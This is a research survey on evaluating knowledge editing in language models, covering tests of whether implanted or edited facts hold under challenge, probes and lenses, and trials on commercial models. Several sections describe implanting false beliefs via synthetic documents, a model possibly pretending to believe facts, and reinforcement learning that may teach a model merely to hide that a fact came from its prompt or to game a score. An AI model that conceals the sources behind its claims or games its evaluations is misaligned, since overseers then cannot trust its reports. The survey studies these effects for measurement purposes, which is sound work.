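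The true-or-false rates may be slightly too low, because Liu and colleagues left out the new facts that a model labeled true both before and after editing but kept those it labeled true before and false after. Suppose a model labels 30 of 100 new facts true before editing. After editing, it labels 27 of those 30 true, and 42 of the other 70. Their rule drops the 27 and gives a rate of 42 out of 73, or 58%. Counting only the 70 facts that the model did not label true at first gives 42 out of 70, or 60%.

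A model that labels every statement true would pass this test, so the evaluator should also ask about the old fact and a third answer. After the glacier edit, the model should label "Howard Glacier is in Europe" true and the same statement about Antarctica or Asia false.

In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, among other forms. They tested only edits for which the unedited model got the direct question wrong, but that model still answered some of the other forms correctly, so each form needs its own baseline. GRACE, which keeps its edits in an added memory, was among the best methods on the direct questions but did worse than the unedited model on the other forms.

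### When the old answer comes up again

Conversations often mention the old answer, and this alone can bring it back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, put one of three texts before the prompt used for the edit. One was a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, another repeated the old answer, and the third asked whether the old fact was true, as in "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" These are the shares of cases in which an edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer:

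| Method | Success without added text | Old answer after summary | Old answer after repetition | Old answer after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| ROME | 100% | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases where this kind of failure had occurred, so these shares do not show how often edits fail in general. The shares are more useful for comparing methods. For example, AlphaEdit looks perfect without the added text but is the least stable of the three after a summary.

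To find where in the network the old answer returns, Xie and colleagues replaced the model's internal state at one layer with its state from a run that included the added text. When they did this in the later layers, at the last position before the answer, the old answer became more probable than the new one. Much of the change came from particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge. But all three added texts are about the old answer and normally name it, so the heads may partly be copying it from the prompt. Adding text about an unrelated wrong answer would help separate the two explanations.

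An evaluator can also challenge the model after it answers. Huang and colleagues did so for up to ten turns, with messages such as "Your answer to the original question is wrong." In-context editing did very well on the direct questions but held up poorly under the challenges. With Llama2-7B, every method's score fell sharply over the challenges, while the scores for ROME and MEMIT barely changed with Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. The score was the share of "yes" replies, though, so a model that had become inclined to say yes would also score high.

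Even a mild challenge can make an edited model inconsistent. In one case from *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024), an edit made Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model correctly said he is a biologist but then gave confused answers about who wrote the book. Other edited models gave the new answer, then denied having given it and went back to the old one.

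Unedited models also sometimes abandon facts they learned well when a user keeps challenging them. Suppose a model abandons 40% of its edited facts when challenged. The edits are only slightly weaker than normal knowledge if it also abandons 35% of comparable facts learned in ordinary training, but much weaker if it abandons only 5% of them. Few published tests include this comparison, which requires only text.

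A model that keeps giving the new answer when challenged may still retain the old fact. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered the original answer for 80% of the edited facts they tested, so editing may suppress a fact without erasing it.

### Using the fact without being asked about it

People who believe something also use it when nobody asks them about it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same pattern in edited models. It defines belief depth as how far an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. The criteria are whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it maintains the fact under scrutiny, and whether it represents the fact internally as it does true statements.

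They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, normally one at a time, and compared three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written for each fact. The second was AlphaEdit, applied to simple statements drawn from a longer account of the fact. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on generated documents written as though the fact were true. For each fact, they used 40,000 of these documents, including invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

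One of the implanted facts is that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The questions tested this fact indirectly. One asked the model to write code for a smart oven, another asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and a third asked for an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A string search for "450" could check the oven code but not the budget, so Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each reply fitted the implanted fact or the true one better.

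The prompts and SDF did well on these indirect tests, except with the most absurd facts. AlphaEdit did badly, often implanting one part of a fact but not a coherent account of it. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is meant for short associations such as a person's mother tongue. To use it, Slocum and colleagues had to break several paragraphs into separate statements, and either lost the connections between them or made the statements too long for the method to work well. Adding more rewordings did not consistently help.

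When challenged, prompted models often abandoned the implanted fact, while SDF models usually defended it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. In one test, the model was told that it had learned something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns.

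Prompted facts probably failed here because the prompt left intact what the model had originally learned. When the model writes code for an oven, nothing in the task leads it to question the temperature in its instructions. An instruction to say what it actually believes can lead it to set the prompt aside and give its original answer, which is still available. With SDF, the implanted fact is in the weights, so there is no separate passage to disregard. Because only the prompted model has two conflicting instructions, the challenge may also partly measure which one it obeys.

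SDF did not work equally well for every kind of fact:

| Kind of false fact | Example | How SDF facts fared under challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Generally held |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Generally held |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held |
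| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way |

In the gravity example, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An evaluator who gave it only physics problems would have concluded that the edit had worked completely, so one test is not enough.

Slocum and colleagues also considered whether SDF models might only be pretending to believe the implanted facts. For comparison, they told an unmodified model to pretend that the false facts were true. It did well on direct and multiple-choice questions, but its score dropped when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. SDF models largely kept their answers under scrutiny, so they were not pretending in the way the prompted model was. The comparison can't rule out that training had taught them a more persistent kind of pretence.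 Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning also did not consistently weaken six facts implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers.

### What happens to ambiguous replies

Slocum and colleagues discarded replies when the judge couldn't tell which fact they supported. Suppose 60 of 100 replies support the new fact, 20 support the old one and 20 are ambiguous. Their method gives a success rate of 60 out of 80, or 75%, rather than 60%. TE would give 70% if the ambiguous replies named neither answer, because it gives such replies half a point.

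The problem grows with the share of discarded replies. If 90% of the remaining replies support the new fact, those replies make up about 86% of all replies when the judge discards 5%, but only 54% when it discards 40%. A model's score can therefore rise when its replies become vaguer on the questions where it would otherwise give the old answer.

Leaving out refusals can also hide much of what an edit achieved. When Slocum and colleagues asked openly about events after the model's training data ended, the unedited model refused to answer about 50% of the time and the fine-tuned model about 20%. They calculated the scores only from the replies that gave an answer. If both models had scored 90%, the unedited model would have supported the false version in 45% of all its replies and the fine-tuned one in 72%. Reports that publish such a rate should also give the number of discarded replies.

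### Replies that credit the prompt

In-context editing also raises the question of whether a model that uses the new fact treats it as its own knowledge or as something it has been told. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, count a reply as a success only if it follows the false fact and does not name the prompt as the source. "The facts provided say that Howard Glacier is in Europe" therefore fails, although it would pass a containment check and get the maximum TE score.

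In one study, researchers tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, putting each fact in the tag before its document, and tested it on facts it had not seen. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. An appendix gives lower rates for replies that never cite the prompt, about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000, so the main figures may not consistently exclude replies that do cite it.

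Those test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. The method also works on facts from other sources, but less well. On 50 false claims from FEVER and RippleEdits, the rate without citing the prompt was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and 0.6 after training on 4,000.

How a test treats replies that mention the prompt can reverse its conclusion. When Sutradhar and Roger trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it followed the false fact in about 90% of its replies, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in 20% or fewer. This model would look like a success under a containment check, which only tests whether the reply contains the false fact.

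However, citing a source does not show disbelief, since people can believe something and still say where they read it. The rule suits this experiment, whose goal was to make prompted facts work like ordinary knowledge, but it would be too strict for a company that only needs the current price.

This test is also hard to apply without access to the model's reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger's judge read both the reasoning and the answer, and some models mention the prompt only in their reasoning. If a commercial interface hides the reasoning, the evaluator will miss those mentions and count too many successes.

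To reduce the mentions, Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it followed the false fact without naming the tag or the system prompt. This is almost exactly what the belief rate measures. The rate rose, but they warn that the model may have learned only to avoid mentioning the tag. In one unsuccessful run, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning. A score is much weaker evidence once it has been used as the training target, which is also a concern with postEdit's scores on TE and SE.

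Other tests can still provide some independent evidence. Sutradhar and Roger tested 80 false facts by telling the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the fact. The original model still asserted the false fact in 0.6% of the conversations, compared with 47% after training on documents and 55% after reinforcement learning. The reward did not cover these conversations, so the improvement suggests that the model learned more than just not to mention the tag. Models trained on a single fact with ordinary SDF continued to assert it more often.

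### Looking inside the model

With an open model, researchers can also examine the internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input, to separate true statements from false ones on general topics, then applied it to the implanted facts. For most facts implanted by prompt or SDF, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

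This result does not fit well with the earlier finding that the prompted models often stopped asserting the same facts when challenged. The probe may detect what a model treats as true in the current context, whether or not the model would keep asserting it when challenged.

A stricter probe gave a different result. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 unimplanted facts for comparison. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, including implanted falsehoods, and tested it on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the implanted false facts. It missed only SDF facts about recent events, including all those set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set before.

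Identifying a fact as implanted does not prove that the model disbelieves it. For instance, the probe may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' style, since they contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. Including implanted true facts in the training helped control for this but did not rule it out.

Sutradhar and Roger looked more directly for signs of disbelief. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates the activations in a middle layer into the words that they would tend to make the model produce later. At each point in the text, they took the ten words that the lens ranked highest and counted those related to falsity, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese. A model that reads a statement and takes it to be false should produce more of them, even if it never writes them. The table gives the average count just after the model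 had read the fact:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF, one fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF, one fact | A false fact used to train another model | 0.324 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | False | 0.013 |

The first four rows suggest that the lens measures something relevant, since it showed signs of doubt in the SDF model about other facts but not about the model's own implanted fact. The last two rows suggest that the model trained on many tagged facts did not register a new false fact as false.

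The last row could also mean that training taught the model not to evaluate anything inside the tag, which would remove the falsity words without producing belief. Sutradhar and Roger found that after training, the count of falsity words also fell for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Inside the tag, it fell almost to zero. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave similar results, so the drop does not seem to come from a lens that no longer suited the model.

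The lens also did poorly at predicting which facts the model would maintain when challenged. In the model trained only on documents, the falsity count for a fact had almost no correlation with how often the model maintained it (0.03). After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so the model was somewhat less likely to maintain facts with more falsity words. The lens distinguishes the original model from the trained ones much better than it distinguishes one implanted fact from another.

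### Two views of adoption

These experiments rest on two ideas of what it means to adopt a fact. The first is that a model has adopted a fact if it consistently behaves as though the fact were true across enough different situations. This is close to the view of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, cited by Slocum and colleagues, that people and machines have a belief if attributing it to them reliably predicts what they do. The second is that adoption requires a change in how the model represents the fact, regardless of its replies. Paul Churchland, another philosopher they cite, tried to explain the mind through the workings of the brain.

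Anyone can check the behavioural view, and behaviour is what affects users. Its weakness is that it is unclear how much testing is enough. The gravity model would have passed a test of any number of physics problems, and Sutradhar and Roger's reinforcement learning shows that training can target a known set of tests. A model may still give the old answer in a rare situation that nobody tested.

Internal readings could in principle reveal such a hidden weakness before it affects a reply, but researchers have not agreed on which internal signs indicate belief. The general probe gave positive results for prompted facts that did not hold up later, the stricter one may respond to the style of the training documents, and the model edited with RLEdit chose the old answer despite a large probability margin. Researchers learned how far to trust each measure by comparing it with the model's behaviour.

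The behavioural view is therefore the better working definition for judging a single edit, provided that the tests include indirect uses of the fact and challenges to it as well as direct questions. Examining the model's internals is useful if it predicts failures that those tests miss. It matters most when the model has an incentive to behave well in the test and differently elsewhere, because more tests of the same kind would then reveal little more.

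### Which tests need only text

| Test | Is text enough? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between the old and new answers | Yes | Both orders of the options |
| Negated and true-or-false questions | Yes | Questions about the old fact and a third answer |
| Editing with a denial of the fact | Yes, for scoring | The ability to make the edit |
| Old answer mentioned first, or a challenge afterwards | Yes | Control over the conversation |
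| Indirect tasks, consequences and estimates | Yes | A judge or human rater |
| Replies that credit the prompt | Partly | The model's reasoning, if it has any |
| Probability margin | No | Probabilities of both answers |
| Probes, lenses and replaced internal states | No | The model's activations |

Text-only tests can still mislead if an edit has made the model more credulous in general. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, compared with 0.343 for models that had learned a single false fact through SDF. An evaluator can check for general credulity by asking the same questions about similar false facts that nobody has implanted. If the model also says that Beardmore Glacier is in South America and defends the claim when challenged, its answers about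 Howard Glacier are weak evidence that the edit worked.

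## Trials on commercial models

Most of the experiments on whether a model adopts a fact used open models, because the researchers had to change weights or read activations. On a commercial model, evaluators usually have only the text scores. Song and colleagues used theirs to compare editing methods on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of ChatGPT from March 2023. These are the averages over simple, rephrased and out-of-scope queries, with 500 of each per dataset, in per cent:

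| Method | CounterFact TE | CounterFact SE | zsRE TE | zsRE SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the edit | 78.6 | 76.5 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| IKE | 88.5 | 87.7 | 91.2 | 91.8 |
| SERAC | 93.0 | 92.7 | 97.9 | 97.0 |
| SERAC with ChatGPT as the substitute model | 93.2 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| postEdit | 97.0 | 94.7 | 99.0 | 97.2 |

Much of the difference comes from whether a method applies an edit to the right queries. On CounterFact's rephrased queries, stating the edit alone scored slightly higher on TE than IKE's 32 worked examples (86.7% against 85.8%), but on out-of-scope queries it scored 63.8% against IKE's 85.4%. postEdit's advantage over SERAC was largest on rephrased queries (94.7% against 87.4%). SERAC applies an edit only if the query is similar enough to it. When Song and colleagues gave postEdit the same similarity test, its SE on rephrased queries fell from 92.1% to 85.2%,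 slightly below SERAC's 87.3%.

### Where TE and SE disagree

postEdit's gap between TE and SE on simple CounterFact queries (96.8% against 92.5%) means that the two scores disagreed on at least 22 of the 500 replies. The length of postEdit's replies cannot be the whole explanation. On rephrased queries, the gap was 2.6 points for CounterFact and 3.2 for zsRE, although ChatGPT's original replies were almost three times as long for CounterFact.

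On zsRE's out-of-scope queries, IKE scored 83.1% on SE and 78.0% on TE. Rewording may be one cause of the gap. If the model named "Denis Dyack" as a game's designer before the edit and wrote only "Dyack" afterward, SE would be the better measure because it would deduct nothing, while TE would deduct half a point.

The other possible cause is an edit that spreads to an unrelated question. If the edit moves the star cluster NGC 6604 to Andromeda, and the model then names "Andromeda" as the game's designer, the reply rightly scores 0 on TE but still gets half a point on SE. This would also explain why IKE's two scores were almost equal on CounterFact's out-of-scope queries (85.4% and 85.3%). Those queries closely resemble the edit, so the NLI model may misclassify a spread edit as the edited fact. If each disagreement is worth half a point, about 51 of the 500 zsRE replies account for the gap,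 few enough for a person to read.

SERAC and postEdit both scored 100% on TE for zsRE's out-of-scope queries, so the TE code almost certainly searched the replies to those queries for the model's own earlier answer. The published pseudocode searches for the edit's old answer instead.

### How much of the original reply survives

Song and colleagues also measured retention, or how much of the original reply's wording and meaning survives the edit, apart from the edited fact. For an in-scope query, the program replaces the old answer in the original reply and the new answer in the edited reply with the word "mask", then compares the two texts in two ways.

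The wording score is ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. If $P$ is the share of the edited reply's words that also occur in the original, and $R$ is the share of the original's words that also occur in the edited reply, the score is

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the meaning score, a small model called SBERT turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score measures how similar the two lists are. Out-of-scope replies go through the same comparisons without masking, since the edit should not have changed them.

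Two edits can both succeed and still differ greatly in retention. When asked for Marcel Maupi's nationality, ChatGPT originally replied "Marcel Maupi was a French national." The table shows the wording score for each method's reply, calculated from the formula, and for a reply that the edit did not change:

| Reply after the edit | TE | Wording retention |
|---|---|---|
| "Italian." (IKE) | 1 | 0.29 |
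| "Marcel Maupi was Italian." (SERAC) | 1 | 0.80 |
| "Marcel Maupi was an Italian national." (postEdit) | 1 | 0.83 |
| "Marcel Maupi was a French national." (failed edit) | 0 | 0.83 |

postEdit loses some retention only because "Italian" needs "an" instead of "a". The failed edit gets the same score because the program masks "Italian" in the edited reply and leaves "French" as it is.

Retention scores can be lower for better edits. When postEdit changed "Manchester, England" to "Bilbao, Spain" in the reply about I Am Kloot, the wording score was 0.88 because "Spain" was not in the original, whereas "Bilbao, England" would have scored 1.

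Averaged over all CounterFact queries, wording retention was 22.0% for IKE, 56.4% for SERAC and 92.7% for postEdit. Meaning retention was 53.4%, 75.7% and 95.9%, respectively. Song and colleagues argue that an edit should change only the words that concern the edited fact, to keep side effects small. If a company's assistant normally writes full sentences, customers would notice if it gave one-word answers to questions that touched on an updated fact.

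However, an edit can take effect without the reply keeping its original style. "Italian." is a complete and correct answer, and some users would prefer it. The comparison also favours postEdit by design, because postEdit starts from the original reply, which IKE and SERAC's substitute model do not receive. Evaluators should report retention separately from TE and SE, because averaging the three would let close copying of the original offset failed edits.

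Retention is more informative for out-of-scope queries, because an edit should not change those replies. IKE's wording retention on these queries was only 22.8% on CounterFact, although its TE was 85.4%. Its prompt mostly preserved the facts but changed how ChatGPT wrote about them. To interpret this score, the evaluator also needs the retention score between two replies from the unedited model to the same query.

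### Trained to pass the test

Ranking postEdit by TE and SE is partly circular, because its rewriting model learned only from edited replies that had received full marks on both. The model may therefore have learned to fit the scores' mistakes, such as TE's penalty for correct replies that also mention the old answer.

Most of postEdit's lead in SE on CounterFact depended on the filter. Without it, postEdit's average SE fell from 94.7% to 93.5% (from 92.5% to 90.6% on simple queries), and its lead over the next best method fell from 1.36 points to 0.22. Song and colleagues give no TE results without the filter, so its effect on postEdit's larger TE lead is unknown.

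The filter may simply have removed GPT-4's failed edits, which should improve any training set. Grading both versions of postEdit with a measure that played no part in the filtering, such as human ratings, would distinguish real improvement from learning to score well on the test used for filtering. Song and colleagues had human ratings for 300 outputs but published only how well those ratings correlated with the automatic scores, not the average rating for each method.

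### Fine-tuning services in 2024

None of these methods changes ChatGPT's weights. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services for commercial models, using three OpenAI models and two Gemini models. All five were several generations old by late 2026, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Two of their datasets contained new facts, from news reports of September 2024 and descriptions of invented people. The other two contained changes to existing facts. One had real updates to medical guidelines, and the other had invented new names for parts of scikit-learn, a programming library. They trained the models on questions and short answers, then asked about the same facts in another form. GPT-4o received each reply and the expected answer, and judged whether they matched. The results, in per cent, were:

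| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, question used in training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| News, reworded question | 98 | 66 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented people, reworded question | 89 | 35 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Programming, writing code with the new name | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Medicine, advice on a patient | 54 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 22 |

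Wu and colleagues report that the OpenAI and Gemini models averaged 37% accuracy on new knowledge and 19% on updated knowledge. The three OpenAI models averaged about 60% and 25%, while the Gemini models averaged about 1% and 10%.

The researchers conclude that updating a fact is harder than adding one, perhaps because the new information has to displace the old. But their tests of updated facts were also more demanding. The model only had to answer a reworded question about a new fact, but had to write working code or advise on a patient using an updated one. Testing both kinds of fact with reworded questions would have shown whether the old knowledge was the obstacle.

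The reported scores may be slightly too high, because Wu and colleagues trained each model for several lengths of time and reported the best result. With only about 50 questions in some tests, choosing the best of several results can add a few points by luck.

The models also applied new facts where they shouldn't have. One news question was about the temperature at the first pitch in Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024, which was 103 degrees. When the question gave a date in 2030 instead, a fine-tuned model still answered 103 degrees. The OpenAI models correctly answered at most 10% of questions with such changed dates. An evaluator who asked only the original question would have given all three a perfect score.

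Other research on Gemini suggests the training format was part of the problem. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) ran more than 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Gemini 1.5 models. After training on Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 11% of questions about them correctly, as graded by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Training on questions and answers worked much better. But Wu and colleagues also used questions and answers, and their Gemini models still failed to memorise them, so the settings of Google's service may also have contributed.

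Zhao and colleagues also trained models to write in one of ten tones, such as formal or sarcastic. The grader matched 96.3% of the replies to the right tone. A change in how a fine-tuned model writes is therefore poor evidence that it has learned the facts in its training data.

### Prompted edits in 2025 and 2026

More recent trials on commercial models mostly put the new fact in the prompt. Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, improved on IKE with a small model that chooses which worked examples to include. They call the method DR-IKE and tested it on Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's interface. Their text measure is the share of replies that give the new answer or, for neighbouring facts, the original one:

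| Method | Direct question | Rephrased question | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 69% | 52% | 57% |
| DR-IKE | 91% | 83% | 46% |

DR-IKE made edits succeed more often, but Gemini then gave the original answer for fewer than half of the neighbouring facts. The harmonic mean of the three figures still rises from 0.59 to 0.67, so a combined score would not show this loss. Nafee and colleagues do not report what share of the neighbouring facts Gemini answered correctly without any edit. IKE did almost no harm if that share was only 60%, but both methods did a great deal of harm if it was 95%.

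The training method probably explains the trade-off. DR-IKE's small model is rewarded when the edited model gives the new answer, which is also the main measure in the test, so the test is partly circular, as it was with postEdit. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this reward teaches the small model to leave out examples that protect neighbouring facts. They added penalties for losing those facts, which raised the share preserved on a small Llama model from 41.0% to 63.4%. They recommend in-context editing for black-box models, but they tested their version only on open models and scored it with token probabilities.

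Some editing methods need more than a model's text output. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) compared several methods on GPT-4o mini, using 300 questions from MQuAKE. Two of the competing methods include steps that cannot run on a commercial model, such as reading its full output probabilities, so a small Llama model carried out those steps. The paper's own method scored highest, but using the Llama model may have lowered the scores of those two methods.

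Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested true updates instead of counterfactual ones in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*. They first asked each model about each fact ten times, and counted the fact as unknown unless the right answer was the most common reply. This is a useful way to find out from text alone what a model knew beforehand. They then put the missing facts in the prompt and asked multi-step questions, such as where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born.

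GPT-5 mini graded the final answers to these questions. GPT-4.1 mini got 49.8% right without the added facts and 93.7% with them. On a stricter measure, which also required the model's written reasoning to entail every fact needed for the answer, its score rose from 22.9% to 70.8%. Some of the right answers that failed the stricter measure may have been coincidences, for example if the old and new prime ministers' spouses were born in the same place. For others, the model may have used the new fact without writing it down. The stricter measure can't distinguish between these cases.

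On coding tasks, Feng and colleagues ran the programs instead of asking a judge. Supplying the correct details of the library functions raised GPT-4.1 mini's pass rate only from 48.0% to 49.2%. A model can therefore fail a task even when it is given the correct fact the task depends on, so a failed task is weak evidence that the edit failed.

### When the model refuses the edit

Prompted edits work only if the model accepts the information in the prompt. When Song and colleagues tried IKE on LLaMA2-70B-chat, the model often rejected it. postEdit avoided these refusals because the original model is never given the edit. Fine-tuning does not always prevent refusals. After Wu and colleagues trained Gemini models on the invented people, the models mostly still replied that no such person was known.

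Whether a model refuses an edit also depends on how the prompt phrases it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, stated the same false facts in 19 ways to 18 open models. A model counted as persuaded only if it answered "yes" to a question about the false fact and "no" to one about the true fact. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to authority were especially persuasive. Reports of someone else's belief and uncertain wording such as "might be" were much less so. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to be harder to persuade. The largest model tested had only about 30 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether this pattern holds for the biggest commercial models.

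Someone who tries only one prompt wording could wrongly conclude that a model can't be edited, when the problem is a weak prompt. It is better to try several wordings on a separate set of edits, then use the best one in the test.

The provider may also have intended the model to refuse. Companies have good reason to train models to resist false claims, and most test edits are false. A model that rejects "Howard Glacier is in Europe" may accept a correct new price. High refusal rates on CounterFact are therefore weak evidence of how models handle real corrections, although models sometimes resist those too. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 why María Corina Machado had been given the prize, which she had won a few months earlier. ChatGPT insisted on a false account. This is a single anecdote, and the question only implied that she had won.

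More systematic evidence suggests that the conflict can be mild, but its measured size depends on the grader. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had language models write text from true and counterfactual data. When Kimi K3 graded the texts from 1 to 5, the counterfactual ones scored only 0.05 points lower. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the grader, the difference was three to four times as large. The paper relies mainly on Kimi K3 because its scores agreed more closely with those of human annotators.

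To find out how many refusals the edit causes, an evaluator should ask the same questions without it. If the model refuses 10% of the questions without the edit and 12% with the edit in the prompt, the edit is responsible for only about two percentage points.

### When the provider changes the model

A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing changed except the edit. With a commercial model, the provider may also have updated the model between the two tests, perhaps without announcing it. The effect depends on the kind of query:

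| What the evaluator sees | How an update could cause it | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a true new answer | The updated model learned the fact in training | The edit worked |
| Out-of-scope answers change | The updated model knows different facts | The edit did damage |
| The wording changes | The updated model writes in another style | The edit lowered retention |
| The model refuses more often | The updated model trusts prompts less | The editing method is weak |

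No ordinary update will teach a model that Howard Glacier is in Europe, so counterfactual edits like this one prevent the first mistake but not the others.

An update can also invalidate the test questions, since the updated model might not have given the old answer to all of them.

An undated model name can refer to different versions at different times, so a second team may not be able to tell whether it is testing the same model. Naming a dated version reduces this risk. Song and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues name dated versions, while Nafee and colleagues give only "Gemini-2.0-Flash". Even a dated version is useful only until the provider withdraws it, so there is good reason to keep every reply with its date and settings.

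The best protection against mistaking other changes for effects of the edit is to test the edited and unedited systems at the same time, alternating between them. Suppose 30 of 200 out-of-scope answers (15%) differ from those collected a month earlier. If 24 of 200 answers from the unedited system have also changed, the edit probably accounts for only about three of those 15 percentage points. For a prompted edit, the unedited system is the same model without the added text. For fine-tuning, it is the version the provider started from.

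As a substitute for this control, an outsider who can't switch the edit off can ask the same set of unrelated questions in both tests. If many of those answers also change, the provider has probably updated the model, and the outsider can't attribute changes in answers about the edited subject to the edit. If they stay the same, an update is less likely, but one could still have affected only the subject of the edit.
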